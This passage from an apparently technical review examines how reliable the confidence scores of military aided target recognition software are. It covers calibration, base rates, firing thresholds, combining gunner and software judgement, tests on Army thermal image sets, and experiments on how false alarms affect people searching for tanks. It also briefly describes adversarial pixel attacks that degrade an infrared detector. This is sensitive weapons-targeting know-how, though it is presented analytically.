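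If a recogniser was trained on equal numbers of tanks and other objects, the odds of a tank in training were 1 to 1. If one object in ten in the field is a tank, the odds there are 1 to 9. A score of 0.9, which equals odds of 9 to 1, then becomes 9 × 1/9, or odds of 1 to 1, which is a probability of 0.5. If only one object in a hundred is a tank, the same score becomes a probability of about 0.08. With more than two classes, the software multiplies each class's score by the class's share of objects in the field divided by its share in training, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

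The correction assumes that only the proportions have changed. If the tanks also have colder engines than the tanks in the training data, the correction gives a wrong answer, and the error can't be detected from the calculation.

Someone also has to know the new base rate. *Definitions and Performance Measures* suggests that intelligence about enemy forces can supply it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate it from the new images. Their program starts with the proportions in the training set, corrects all the scores, takes the average corrected score of each class as its new proportion, and repeats this until the proportions stop changing. In a test on artificial data, the network had trained on equal numbers of each class, but one class made up only 10% of the new cases. The program estimated 14.7%. Correcting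 the scores with this estimate raised the share of correct labels from 90.1% to 93.6%, and using the true base rate raised it to 94.0%. However, each estimate used 1,000 new cases, and a tank crew may see only a handful of vehicles in a day.

The relevant base rate is the share of targets among the candidates that reach the classifier, so it depends on the detector that selects them. The scout vehicle's detector passes on a fixed number of candidates even from a field with no targets. In that case, every candidate the classifier labels "tank" is a false alarm, whatever its score.

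### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Software that marks only objects above a certain score has a threshold, and its designers or users can move it. Suppose the recogniser in the first example marked 90% of the tanks and 5% of the other objects because its threshold was 0.7. Here is what might happen to the same 1,000 objects at other settings:

| Threshold | Tanks marked (of 10) | Other objects marked (of 990) | Share of marks that are tanks |
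|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| 0.7 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 297 | 3% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, first used by engineers for radar in the 1950s, plots the share of targets marked against the share of other objects marked at every possible threshold. According to Ratches, the US Army's night vision laboratory draws one by having a computer sort the software's marks by confidence and work down from the highest, plotting true detections and false alarms as it goes. A better recogniser's curve rises more steeply because more of its high scores belong to targets. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target. It is 1 for a perfect recogniser and 0.5 for one that guesses.

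The ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show whether they are calibrated. For example, raising the constant *a* in the scout vehicle's detector raises the scores but keeps the candidates in the same order, so the curve does not change. The curve also does not depend on the base rate. At the same point on the curve, with 90% detection and 5% false alarms, 15% of the marks could be tanks, or 95%. A manufacturer could therefore show an excellent curve for software whose marks are mostly wrong in the field.

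Ratches warns that each curve holds only for one algorithm, scene, training set and test set. *Definitions and Performance Measures* says nobody can be sure a threshold will perform on new data as it did in the test.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

How high the threshold should be depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a target, *C*(false) the cost of acting against something that isn't one, and *C*(miss) the cost of failing to act against something that is. A right decision costs nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*(false), and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *C*(miss). Acting is the better choice if

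(1 − *p*) × *C*(false) < *p* × *C*(miss),

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*(false) / (*C*(false) + *C*(miss)).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If firing at the wrong object is nine times as bad as letting a tank go, the threshold is 0.9, and the gunner should not fire at a probability of 0.8 even though the object is probably a tank. Similarly, Elkan points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

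The same score can justify marking an object on the gunner's display but not firing at it. Marking the wrong thing wastes a few seconds of the gunner's time. If missing a tank is 19 times as bad as that, the software should mark everything with a probability above 0.05 of being a tank, a threshold far too low for firing.

The gunner can also keep looking. Suppose a wrong shot carries a loss of 9 units and a missed tank a loss of 1. If the probability that the object is a tank is 0.8, the expected loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for firing and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for holding fire. A closer look that would settle the question is better than either if the loss from the delay is less than 0.8. The rule for two actions omits this option, but the principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected loss applies to any number of actions.

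The rule works only if *p* is the probability of what the decision depends on, which for firing is "enemy tank", not just "tank". If nine out of ten tanks in the area are hostile and the image does not show which side a tank belongs to, a correct probability of 0.8 for "tank" gives only 0.72 for "enemy tank".

The rule can also give the wrong decision when scores are poorly calibrated. Suppose a wrong shot is four times as bad as a miss, so the threshold is 0.8. In the calibration table above, labels with an average score of 0.9 were right only 70% of the time. A gunner following the rule would fire, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 if a miss counts as 1, although the expected loss from holding fire is only 0.7. When a classifier's scores are too extreme but rank objects correctly, Elkan recommends finding the best threshold by experiment instead of taking it from the formula.

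Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that base rates and the harm from errors affect the best threshold only through one ratio, the base rate of targets times the harm of a miss, divided by the base rate of non-targets times the harm of a false alarm. Cutting the odds of meeting a tank to a tenth therefore calls for the same change in threshold as making a false alarm ten times as harmful.

The costs are hard to set because there is no agreed figure for the death of an allied crew, and the cost of a miss depends on whether the tank has seen the gunner. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. Someone who counts destroying an enemy tank as a gain and failing to destroy it as a loss has counted the same thing twice. Because the right threshold changes with the mission, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification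 Evaluation* that testers should judge scores over a range of thresholds and base rates. Most of the papers they reviewed from major machine-learning conferences used a single threshold or looked only at the top-ranked cases.

### Adding the gunner's own judgement

The gunner's own reading of the image is also evidence. Suppose gunners call a real tank a tank 90% of the time and call other objects tanks 10% of the time. Dividing 90% by 10% gives a likelihood ratio of 9, which measures how strongly a gunner's call of "tank" supports the software's label. If the software's score is a calibrated 0.8, the odds that the object is a tank are 4 to 1. If the gunner agrees, the odds rise to 4 × 9, or 36 to 1, a probability of 97%. If the gunner disagrees, the likelihood ratio is 10% divided by 90%, or 1/9, and the odds fall to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%.

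Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, tested this method on photographs. For each possible class, they multiplied the network's calibrated score by the probability that a person would choose the label actually given if that class were correct. In one case, a person labelled a bear as a dog, but the network had given "bear" a calibrated score of 0.78, and the combined result was still "bear", with a score of 0.74. On one set of images, the people were wrong 4.6% of the time, the network 6.1% and the combination 2.9%, so combining people's labels with the scores of a less accurate network can still reduce errors.

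The calculation assumes that the person and the software make their mistakes independently. Kerrigan and colleagues found only weak dependence in their data, but a gunner and a recogniser usually look at the same thermal scene through the same camera. Both may mistake a hot rock with the outline of a turret for a tank. If gunners also say "tank" for 60% instead of 10% of the non-tanks that the software has labelled "tank", the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 90/60, or 1.5, and the combined odds are 6 to 1 instead of 36 to 1. The chance of a mistake is then about 14%, but a gunner who assumes independence thinks it is under 3%. If the gunner only repeats what the software displays, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence.

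*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when people make this error, known as correlation neglect. In its mathematical model, advice never harms the decisions of a person who uses it perfectly, but it can harm those of a person who counts shared evidence twice. If the person and the machine share little information, the advice still helps. With a moderate overlap, a weak machine makes the person's decisions worse, and only a much better one improves them. With a large overlap, either the person alone or the machine alone always does better than the aided person. The model measures only the quality of decisions, so it does not settle who ought to make them.

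Other theoretical work also finds that accuracy alone is not enough. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that if the two partners' errors are too strongly correlated, no method of combining their judgements by confidence can beat the better partner. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested current AI models on real forecasting questions and found that their errors generally overlapped too much with people's. However, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites evidence that people's decisions resemble other people's more than they resemble machines', so software may be a more useful second opinion than another crew member. A recogniser may also receive a finer image than the display shows, which gives it evidence the gunner lacks. Evidence from elsewhere, such as a radio reply or a report from another position, is more likely to be independent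 than a second look at the same picture.

### Blurred images and unfamiliar objects

A recogniser can be unsure for two reasons. The image may be too poor, as when a tank 5 kilometres away is so blurred that nobody could tell it from a truck. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and only a better image reduces it. Or the object may be unlike anything in the training images, as a farm tractor might be even when it appears perfectly sharp at 500 metres. This is epistemic uncertainty, and engineers can reduce it with more training examples. Getting closer helps with the distant tank, but it won't help the software recognise the tractor, so in that case the gunner should rely on other evidence.

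One score does not distinguish these cases, but comparing scores from several networks sometimes can. In an ensemble, engineers train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights and compare their scores. Suppose five networks all give a patch 0.8 for "tank". The matching scores suggest that the image is ambiguous. For another patch, the networks give 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The average is again 0.8, but the spread suggests that the training images were not enough to determine how to classify such an object.

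The two parts can be separated exactly. For a yes-or-no question, the total uncertainty is the average score times one minus the average score, here 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. It equals the average of the same product for each network plus the variance of the scores, a measure of how far they spread:

- for the first patch, 0.16 = 0.16 + 0
- for the second patch, 0.16 = 0.036 + 0.124

Disagreement among the networks accounts for more than three quarters of the uncertainty about the second patch and none of the uncertainty about the first. The method's weakness is that all the networks were trained on the same images, so they may all misclassify the tractor as a tank.

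Running several networks is slow on a vehicle's computer. Dropout, a less demanding method, runs one network many times, switching off a different random part each time, and measures how much the scores vary. A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a range of likely values. Lee and Kim note that such networks need a lot of computation and are sometimes less accurate. They favour Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate an answer from similar training examples and whose estimates become less certain as the similarity falls. In the tests with cloudy satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* found that ensembles helped only partly, while a final layer based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud with about the same accuracy.

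Another approach is to measure directly how unfamiliar an object is. Softmax discards the overall level of the raw values, so a tractor whose raw values are all 3 lower than those of the gunner's tank also scores 0.80. The energy score keeps that level because it is based on the logarithm of the sum of *e*^*z* over all the classes, which is 3.2 for the tank and 0.2 for the tractor. Software can also measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, often using the Mahalanobis distance.

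The Army Research Laboratory's *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making* (2021) named aided target recognition as a use for research that aimed to make networks confident only when they were right. Recent results suggest that this is hard for new varieties of a familiar class, such as a type of tank missing from the training images. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to sort photographs into broad categories such as "dog" and "fungus", then tested them on kinds of dog and fungus that were not in the training images. One network's accuracy fell from 91% to 61%, but its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. Its confidence responded more to poor image quality, falling by nearly 19 points instead of 11 when familiar images were degraded enough to cause the same loss of accuracy.

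The remedies did not help much. Temperature scaling reduced this network's calibration error on the new kinds from 0.22 to 0.18. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the familiar images, the softmax score flagged only 6% to 16% of the unfamiliar ones, depending on the image set. The energy score was no better, and the Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse than guessing, because the network had learned to treat all members of a category alike. Starting from a network already trained on a wider range of images reduced the problem, as did having more kinds in each category. Su and colleagues used colour photographs, so the figures may differ for thermal images. But their results suggest that a recogniser trained on two models of tank may give a third model a high score even when it mislabels it.

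### How far the theory goes

The same display can justify very different beliefs. Suppose the recogniser learned from equal numbers of tanks and other objects, shows a score of 0.8 that was calibrated for those proportions, and the gunner also thinks the object is a tank. The probability that both are right depends on how common tanks are and on whether the two share their mistakes:

| | Independent mistakes (likelihood ratio 9) | Shared mistakes (likelihood ratio 1.5) |
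|---|---|---|
| Half of the objects are tanks | 97% | 86% |
| One object in ten is a tank | 80% | 40% |

With a threshold of 0.9, the gunner should fire in only one of the four cases, although the display looks the same in all of them. Theory gives the right decision for each case but cannot determine which case the gunner is in. Which case applies depends on how reliable the scores are on new thermal images, how many targets are present, and how often people and software mistake the same hot rock for a target. It also depends on whether a gunner with a few seconds to decide uses the score even roughly this way, which only experiments with people can show.

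## Tests on recorded thermal images, in familiar and in changed conditions

Engineers measure a recogniser's accuracy by running it on recorded images and comparing its labels with what was in front of the camera. On the US Army's public thermal images, recent recognisers label about 99% of vehicles correctly. Accuracy can fall below 40% when the test images come from a range missing from the training images. The usual measures do not show whether the confidence score also falls.

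### How testers score a recogniser

A test needs a record of what each image contains, called the ground truth. A satellite-positioning device on a vehicle can record its location but not which pixels it covers, so an analyst usually draws a box around the vehicle in the image by hand. *Definitions and Performance Measures* treats these marks as expert opinion. The vehicle's edges can be hard to see in a thermal image because part of it may match the background and its exhaust may heat the ground beside it. The analyst also needs rules about whether the box should include an antenna, a towed trailer or a trail of dust.

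Testers then choose a rule for counting a hit. Some accept any mark within a fixed distance of the target. Most tests of neural networks compare the software's box with the analyst's, and usually count a hit if the shared area is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. This limit can decide the result. Karlson, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input*, worked with a group of 95 detections whose overlap was between 0.6 and 0.7. All of them count as hits with a limit of 0.5, and none do with a limit of 0.75. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, found that some detectors scored badly because the analysts' boxes included the gun barrel and the software's boxes did not, a difference a gunner would hardly notice.

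The number of false alarms also depends on how testers count them. In a video with 30 frames a second, one hot rock can count as 30 false alarms every second, or as one in total if testers count each object only once.

For the labels, testers use a confusion matrix, which has a row for each actual type of vehicle and a column for each label. Here is an invented one for 300 vehicles:

| Actual vehicle | Labelled "tank" | Labelled "truck" | Labelled "personnel carrier" |
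|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 85 | 3 | 12 |
| Truck | 4 | 94 | 2 |
| Personnel carrier | 21 | 3 | 76 |

The correct labels lie on the diagonal and add up to 255, or 85%. Most of the errors are between tanks and personnel carriers. Of the 110 vehicles that the software labeled as tanks, 85 were tanks, or 77%, but this figure holds only for equal numbers of each type. If an enemy column had one truck and eight personnel carriers for every tank, only a third of the "tank" labels would be right. The matrix also leaves out vehicles that the detector missed. According to the textbook, a detector that passes on only the clearest targets makes them easier to classify, which improves the matrix.

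Papers on detectors usually report average precision instead. Precision is the share of marks that are correct, and recall is the share of targets that the software marks. As the score threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and researchers often average it again over the vehicle types. Like the ROC curve, average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so a recogniser can reach an average precision of 99% with badly calibrated scores.

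### The Army's image sets

For years, university researchers had few suitable images to test on. Ratches explains that thermal images of threat vehicles and details of the sensors are usually classified, and groups with foreign students could not get them. They instead developed their algorithms on images of civilian vehicles on American highways, and he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to predict military performance from such work.

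The Army's night vision laboratory therefore filmed an unclassified data set. According to DSIAC, the Defense Department information centre that distributes it, the laboratory used commercial cameras and recorded the weather and the temperature difference between each target and its background. The mid-wave infrared part covers ten types of target in a desert. Eight are military: the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-70 and MT-LB armoured carriers, the BRDM-2 scout car, the 2S3 self-propelled howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun and the towed D-20 gun. The other two are a pickup truck and a sport utility vehicle (SUV). The set also includes people on foot.

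The laboratory filmed each vehicle by day and by night, at distances from 1 to 5 kilometres in steps of 500 metres. Each one-minute video has 1,800 frames and shows the vehicle driving in two full circles so that the camera records it from every side. The 189 mid-wave videos contain about 340,000 frames.

An older set, Comanche, shares its name with the helicopter whose fire control was once the main use Army researchers had in mind for the technology. *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems* (Osahor and Nasrabadi, 2021) describes the set's two parts. One has more than 13,800 images of ten targets, taken in favourable conditions from 72 directions. The other shows targets in varied weather, in hot and cold scenes and among clutter, at distances from 688 to 3,403 metres. Osahor and Nasrabadi trained a network to tell vehicles from background in small cut-out images, using a random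 75% of the cut-outs for training and the rest for testing. The network was right more than 99% of the time.

Recent results on the Army's newer set are just as high. In *FDCT*, Sami, Hasan and colleagues (2025) labelled vehicles using mid-wave images alone, and then using mid-wave and visible-light images together. Two other studies, whose methods were described earlier, used the mid-wave images. In the table, "validation" images are those researchers set aside for choosing settings during training.

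| Study | Task | Division of the images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safdar and colleagues, 2025 | Find and label four vehicle types in whole frames | 8,064 for training and 2,304 for testing, all from 1 to 2.5 km | 99.6% mean average precision |
| Sami and colleagues, 2025 | Label ten types in cropped images | Random: 70% training, 20% testing, 10% validation | 98.1% correct with mid-wave alone, 99.3% with visible light added |
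| Sami and colleagues, 2023 | Label ten types in cropped images | Random: 70% training, 15% testing, 15% validation | 99.2% correct |

In the 2023 study, accuracy stayed above 99% out to 4 kilometres and fell to 93.6% at 5 kilometres, where vehicles are a few pixels high.

### Why near-identical frames inflate the result

A vehicle that turns two full circles in 1,800 frames turns only 0.4 degrees between frames. If researchers put a random 70% of the frames into the training set, the chance that both neighbours of a test frame are missing from it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The other 91% of test frames have a neighbour in the training set that shows the same vehicle a thirtieth of a second earlier or later. The vehicle's second circle also repeats the angles of the first. A network can do well on such a test by remembering its training images, but when a gunner uses it, the training set will not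 include an image of the target from a thirtieth of a second earlier.

The frames of one video share the same vehicle, weather, engine temperature, camera noise and patch of desert. Each type of vehicle has only one daytime and one night-time video at each distance, so a warm track that happens to cross the background of a T-72 video at 2 kilometres can help a network identify the T-72. Cropping the image closely around the vehicle removes much of this background, but not all.

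The repetition also makes the test much smaller than it appears. Safdar and colleagues' 2,304 test images come from 32 videos, which show four vehicles at four distances, by day and by night. The training images come from the same videos. A result from 2,304 unrelated images would be precise to within a fraction of a percentage point, but a result from 32 videos could be affected much more by chance. The result also applies to only one place.

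Two lower results fit this explanation. Arif and Mahalanobis, who used views 5 degrees apart instead of consecutive frames, classified eight vehicle types with 79% accuracy. The 2025 study by Sami and colleagues also tested a smaller collection of 461 image pairs, each with a mid-wave and a long-wave picture of the same scene. A network trained on the mid-wave pictures scored 84%, one trained on the long-wave pictures 91%, and the combination 95%. But these networks also had far fewer images to learn from, which would lower their accuracy anyway. The test set, a fifth of the collection, had only about 92 pairs, so a single error changes the score by about one percentage point.

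A better test keeps whole videos, or preferably whole sites, out of the training set. Researchers who use radar images can measure the difference this makes directly. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) uses a collection of 97,375 radar images of civilian vehicles, which comes with two official ways of dividing the images into training and test sets. One divides them at random, and the other uses two simple scenes for training and three cluttered scenes for testing. This comparison still mixes two effects, because the unfamiliar scenes are also harder.

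### What has changed since 2011

Ratches's 2011 review described aided recognition as having few uses. It performed usefully in low clutter, but in medium and high clutter it produced more false alarms than crews could accept. Naming the vehicle was much less reliable than detecting it. Results were somewhat better from the air, where the background looks less like vehicles and the aircraft's known altitude makes distance easier to estimate. The figures behind these judgements were classified, so he could not include them. Simulated scenes could not replace real ones because they gave a very different rate of false alarms.

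Most recognisers in Ratches's review compared shapes with templates. Cameras were already close to their physical limits, so he thought progress would have to come mainly from new algorithms. Neural networks have since brought that progress, and telling a T-72 from a BMP-2 in the Army's public images is no longer as difficult as it was, if the network has trained on the same scenes.

There is less evidence on false alarms. In both studies by Sami's group, the classifier labelled images already cropped around a vehicle, so it never had to reject other hot objects, such as rocks. Safdar and colleagues' detector searched whole frames, and 99.6% of its detections were correct at the familiar distances. But it had been trained on images of that desert, including the same rocks and bushes that appeared in the test images. Nobody can calculate from public figures how much the false alarm rate in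 unfamiliar clutter has fallen since 2011.

Ratches wrote that any change in the target, its location or its background could change the software's answer, and called this weakness the bane of the technology. Later tests have measured how large this effect still is.

### New distances, sites and sensors

Safdar and colleagues trained their recogniser on vehicles at 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 kilometres and then tested it at 3 kilometres. Its mean average precision fell from 99.6% to 37.7%. About half of its detections were correct, and it found and correctly labelled 44% of the vehicles. Average precision was highest for the T-72, at 62%, and lowest for the pickup truck, at 16%. The researchers suggest that the tank's size and stronger heat pattern helped. The mean average precision of the standard YOLOv5, without their changes for small targets, fell further, from 99.4% to 26.3%.

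A vehicle's image is only a sixth shorter at 3 kilometres than at 2.5. Lack of detail is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the 2023 classifier got 99.5% of vehicles right at 3 kilometres after training on images from that distance. The comparison is rough, since that classifier worked on cropped images and did not have to find the vehicles. Still, it suggests that the 3-kilometre images were hard mainly because they were new. They came from videos that the recogniser had never trained on, with different backgrounds as well as smaller vehicles, so the test cannot separate the effect of distance from the effect of no longer having near-identical frames in the training data.

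The 37.7% figure may be more relevant to a gunner, since an enemy vehicle is unlikely to be at one of the four trained distances in the same desert. But it may also be too pessimistic, because an army would train its recogniser at many distances and places, so new conditions would differ less from the training data.

Liezenga and colleagues tested detectors on images from sites that the detectors had not seen in training. A European research project had filmed people and vehicles, including T-72s, at a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. Only project members had the images, so no public detector could have trained on them. The researchers ran eight families of detectors, most of them trained on everyday photographs. The best reached an average precision of 29.3%, although it only had to tell people from vehicles. For small objects filmed from the air, none reached 10% on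 a stricter measure that also rewards drawing boxes that fit closely around the objects. The paper does not give the cameras' wavelength band, so the figures cannot be taken as results for thermal images specifically.

The team then trained the detectors further on drone footage of Chinese cities. For the best detector, this raised average precision on aerial images from 18.7% to 25.8% but lowered it on ground images from 29.7% to 21.9%. A recogniser that improves at one angle may therefore get worse at another, and a test at only one angle would not reveal the loss. The test can't show how much of the difficulty came from the season, because all the snowy Norwegian images were taken from the ground and all the French images, which were taken in milder weather, were from the air.

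A change of sensor also reduces accuracy. The visible-light classifier that Sami and colleagues built in 2023 without labelled visible-light images classified 71.6% of the vehicles correctly, compared with nearly 99% for a network trained normally on labelled visible-light images of these vehicles. Accuracy rose to 80% when the researchers added labels for 1% of the visible-light images, and to 95% with labels for 10%.

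This suggests that a small number of labelled images from a new sensor can restore most of the lost performance. But dividing the frames at random makes this look easier than it would be in the field. If the researchers drew the 1% evenly, it included about a dozen frames from every video in the test. An army with a new sensor would need labelled images of enemy vehicles in the places where it expects to fight.

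### Vehicles missing from the library, camouflage and decoys

Most of these tests include only vehicle types on which the recogniser has trained, but in war some vehicles will be of other types. A recogniser that always chooses a known type will mislabel all of these. If one vehicle in five is of an unknown type, a recogniser with 99.3% accuracy on known types would label only 79% of all vehicles correctly. Su and colleagues' experiments with colour photographs, described earlier, suggest that the recogniser's confidence scores for unknown vehicles could stay high.

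Testers can measure the problem by placing confusers in the scene. *Definitions and Performance Measures* defines the confuser rejection rate as the percentage of these lookalikes that the software correctly leaves unmarked. If it rejects 30 of 50 civilian trucks, the rate is 60%. The result depends heavily on the choice of confusers, because a few of them, which testers call "bad actors", may cause most of the errors. Testers could run a simple version of this test with the Army's public set by training a recogniser on four of the vehicles and running it on videos of the others.

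The textbook says testers may leave certain targets out of the count when a recogniser misses them, such as those mostly hidden from view or covered by camouflage netting. If a test has 100 tanks, 30 of them under nets, and the software marks 63 of the other 70, the testers can report a detection rate of 90%. A crew facing all 100 tanks could count on only 63 marks, and it probably needs the most help with the tanks under nets.

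A heated decoy causes the opposite error. If it copies the outline and hot areas of a tank, it produces the pattern that the recogniser learned to label "tank", so a high score is expected. The Army's unmanned scout vehicle learned to recognise heated plywood targets, among other objects, so a heated board can be enough to produce a recognisable pattern. Ratches wrote that camouflage and decoys greatly increase the variety a recogniser must handle, but he gave no error rates. Testers also have to agree on whether to count a recogniser's mark on a decoy as a false alarm. If they put decoys in a separate category, the published false alarm rate will not include them.

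### Attacks on infrared detectors

An opponent can also attack the software itself. Osahor and Nasrabadi altered the pixels of vehicles in images from the Comanche set too slightly for a person to notice. This reduced their detector's performance by more than 40%, although an expert could still recognise the vehicles. Larger alterations reduced performance more, and the smallest had almost no effect.

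The researchers changed stored images of vehicles and had full access to the network they were attacking. An enemy in the field would have to change the heat reaching a camera at an unknown distance and angle, usually without a copy of the network. The experiment shows that an infrared detector can fail on an image that looks normal to a person, but not that someone could cause this failure by altering a real vehicle. It also counted only whether the detector marked the target, so it gives no information about scores. The practical risk for a crew is that a gunner who looks only inside the detector's boxes would miss an unmarked tank in plain view.

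### The Air Force's 25% and 90%

One widely quoted case does include a confidence score after conditions changed. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 news report, is based on remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. An experimental target recognition program had performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for multiple missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence indicated that it was right 90% of the time.

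Simpson considered the software's confidence more worrying than its low accuracy. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software. According to the report, the usual remedy is to collect more varied images, but this is harder to do for foreign missiles than for the pedestrians and street lights that self-driving cars must recognise.

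If the 90% was an average score, it exceeded accuracy by 65 percentage points. Under the earlier assumption that a wrong shot is four times as bad as a missed target, a user who trusted a score of 0.9 would fire. If the true probability is 0.25, the expected loss is 0.75 × 4 = 3 for firing and 0.25 for holding fire.

The case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it rests on an official's remark and no test report is publicly known. Simpson did not name the type of sensor, so it is unclear whether the images were thermal. He also did not say how many images the Air Force used, whether "right" meant finding a missile or naming its type, or how he arrived at the 90%. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, and a missile looks very different from above than from the side, although the news report calls the change subtle.

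Even so, the remark is consistent with the controlled experiments on satellite images and photographs described earlier, in which accuracy also fell faster than confidence when the images changed. The thermal studies cannot confirm or contradict it, because Safdar and colleagues and both of Sami's teams measured accuracy or average precision, and neither measure shows how closely the confidence scores matched actual accuracy.

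### Do higher scores mean more hits?

Karlson and colleagues' 2024 study for the Army examined which measures of a detector's performance predict how accurately a gun will aim. It reports that higher confidence goes with a higher chance of hitting a stationary target. This supports the score less directly than it first seems to, because the images were ordinary colour pictures of a drone, and the researchers used the detector's output on the same 760 pictures it had trained on.

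The gun was a computer model that aimed at the centre of each detected box, and a formula for the accuracy of tank guns gave the probability of a hit. The researchers divided 744 of the detections into five groups by how well the box fitted the drone. The average score rose from 0.32 in the worst-fitting group to 1.0 in the best, and the chance of a hit rose with it. Beyond 2 kilometres, the chance of a hit fell below 10% and the score made little difference, because the usual errors of gunnery were much larger than the detector's.

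For single detections, the score was only weakly related to the aiming error. The correlation was −0.29, where −1 would mean that the error fell in a straight line as the score rose and 0 would mean no linear relation. Among the 712 detections that scored 0.99 or more, it was only −0.07. Some detections with scores above 0.8 would have put the aim about 6 metres off at a range of 1 kilometre. The trend was clearer across groups because averaging removes much of this variation, and because the researchers had grouped the detections by how well the box fit, which affects both the score and the aim.

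The results suggest that a high score can indicate a well-placed box, at least on familiar images, but the study did not test whether it indicates a correct label, which a gunner also needs to know. The detector had only drones to find, and a hit meant that the shot would strike the drone. This measures aim, which can be just as accurate when the target is an allied tank or a farm tractor.

### What a recording leaves out

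Recorded images let testers give exactly the same scenes to any number of recognisers, which is a great advantage over field trials. Testers can also change one condition at a time. *Definitions and Performance Measures* suggests checking whether sunlight causes an error by comparing day with night and then testing each hour of the day separately, with and without cloud. If testers kept the scores as well as the labels, they could draw a separate reliability diagram for each hour with almost no extra work.

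The real task is usually harder than such a test, so a poor result is strong evidence against a recogniser, while a good result is weaker evidence for it. According to the textbook, a measured detection rate predicts future performance only to the extent that future images resemble those in the test. It lists ordinary differences that testers forget, such as a vibrating vehicle or dead insects on the window in front of the camera. An enemy may also change its tactics after the test.

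Measuring a very low error rate takes more images than anyone can check. To verify a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 square kilometres, according to the textbook, analysts would have to establish what is on the ground over an area nearly the size of Connecticut. Most recordings also show targets more often than a crew would see them on a battlefield, because people rarely pay to film empty fields at a test range. A confidence score calibrated on these recordings will be too high when the crew meets almost no tanks.

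Tests on recorded images also involve no gunner, so a hot rock labelled "tank" counts as one false alarm whether a crew would dismiss it at a glance or fire at it.

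## Experiments on how an aid's errors change what people find

Researchers test how people respond to a recogniser's errors by giving them an aid that is wrong a fixed share of the time and comparing their searches with and without it. Accurate aids usually help, but people using an aid with many false alarms can find fewer targets than they would alone, and they may not notice that they are doing worse.

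### Misses and false alarms

*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of error directly. The 140 participants (83 students and 57 online workers) clicked on every tank they could find in computer-generated scenes of grassland with trees and buildings. The aid put a small picture of a tank above each object it marked.

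Everyone first searched nine scenes without the aid and then used six versions of it, with reliabilities of 25%, 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% and 100%. They knew that some versions were better than others, but had to judge for themselves how good each one was. For the first group, all the aid's errors were misses, so some tanks had no icon. For the second group, all the errors were false alarms, so some houses had a tank icon. At 25% reliability, the first group saw 9 tanks with icons and 27 without, while the second saw 9 tanks and 27 houses, all with icons.

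Missing icons did not measurably reduce accuracy. As the aid marked fewer tanks, people spent longer on each scene and found the unmarked ones themselves, even when three quarters of the tanks had no icon. But even a fairly small share of false icons made people miss more tanks than they had without any aid, and they also clicked on more houses. People whose aid gave false alarms were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people whose aid missed tanks, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank.

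This is surprising because every tank in the false-alarm group had an icon, so anyone who clicked on all the icons would have missed none. Monfort and colleagues think the false icons overwhelmed people and made them give up. People in this group spent less time searching as the number of false icons rose, and they reported less mental effort than those who had to make up for missing icons. They also accepted more of the wrong icons as the aid got worse, whereas earlier research had suggested that frequent false alarms make people ignore an aid.

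The harm was greater at longer distances. The scenes had groups of buildings at 300, 500 and 700 metres, and people were most likely to miss a tank when it was far away and the scene was full of false icons. They were also more likely to click on a distant house if it had an icon, presumably because they could not see it well enough to check. Monfort and colleagues suggest that if an aid is unreliable at long range, designers could have it mark only nearby targets and tell operators to search farther away themselves.

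The two groups are not quite comparable. "Reliability" meant the share of tanks that had an icon in the first group and the share of icons that were right in the second. The number of tanks also differed, so that at 25% reliability the first group had 36 to find and the second had 9. People tend to miss targets more often when they are rare, which may explain some of the extra misses.

Participants rated their trust in each version after using it. The ratings were about the same in both groups, although one group missed far more tanks, so soldiers may not notice when an aid is harming their performance. Some designs let soldiers adjust how readily the aid marks an object, and a soldier who fears missing a tank has good reason to choose the most sensitive setting. Monfort and colleagues warn that the extra false alarms may make the soldier miss more tanks, and recommend limits on the setting,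 training, or both.

### The 70% rule

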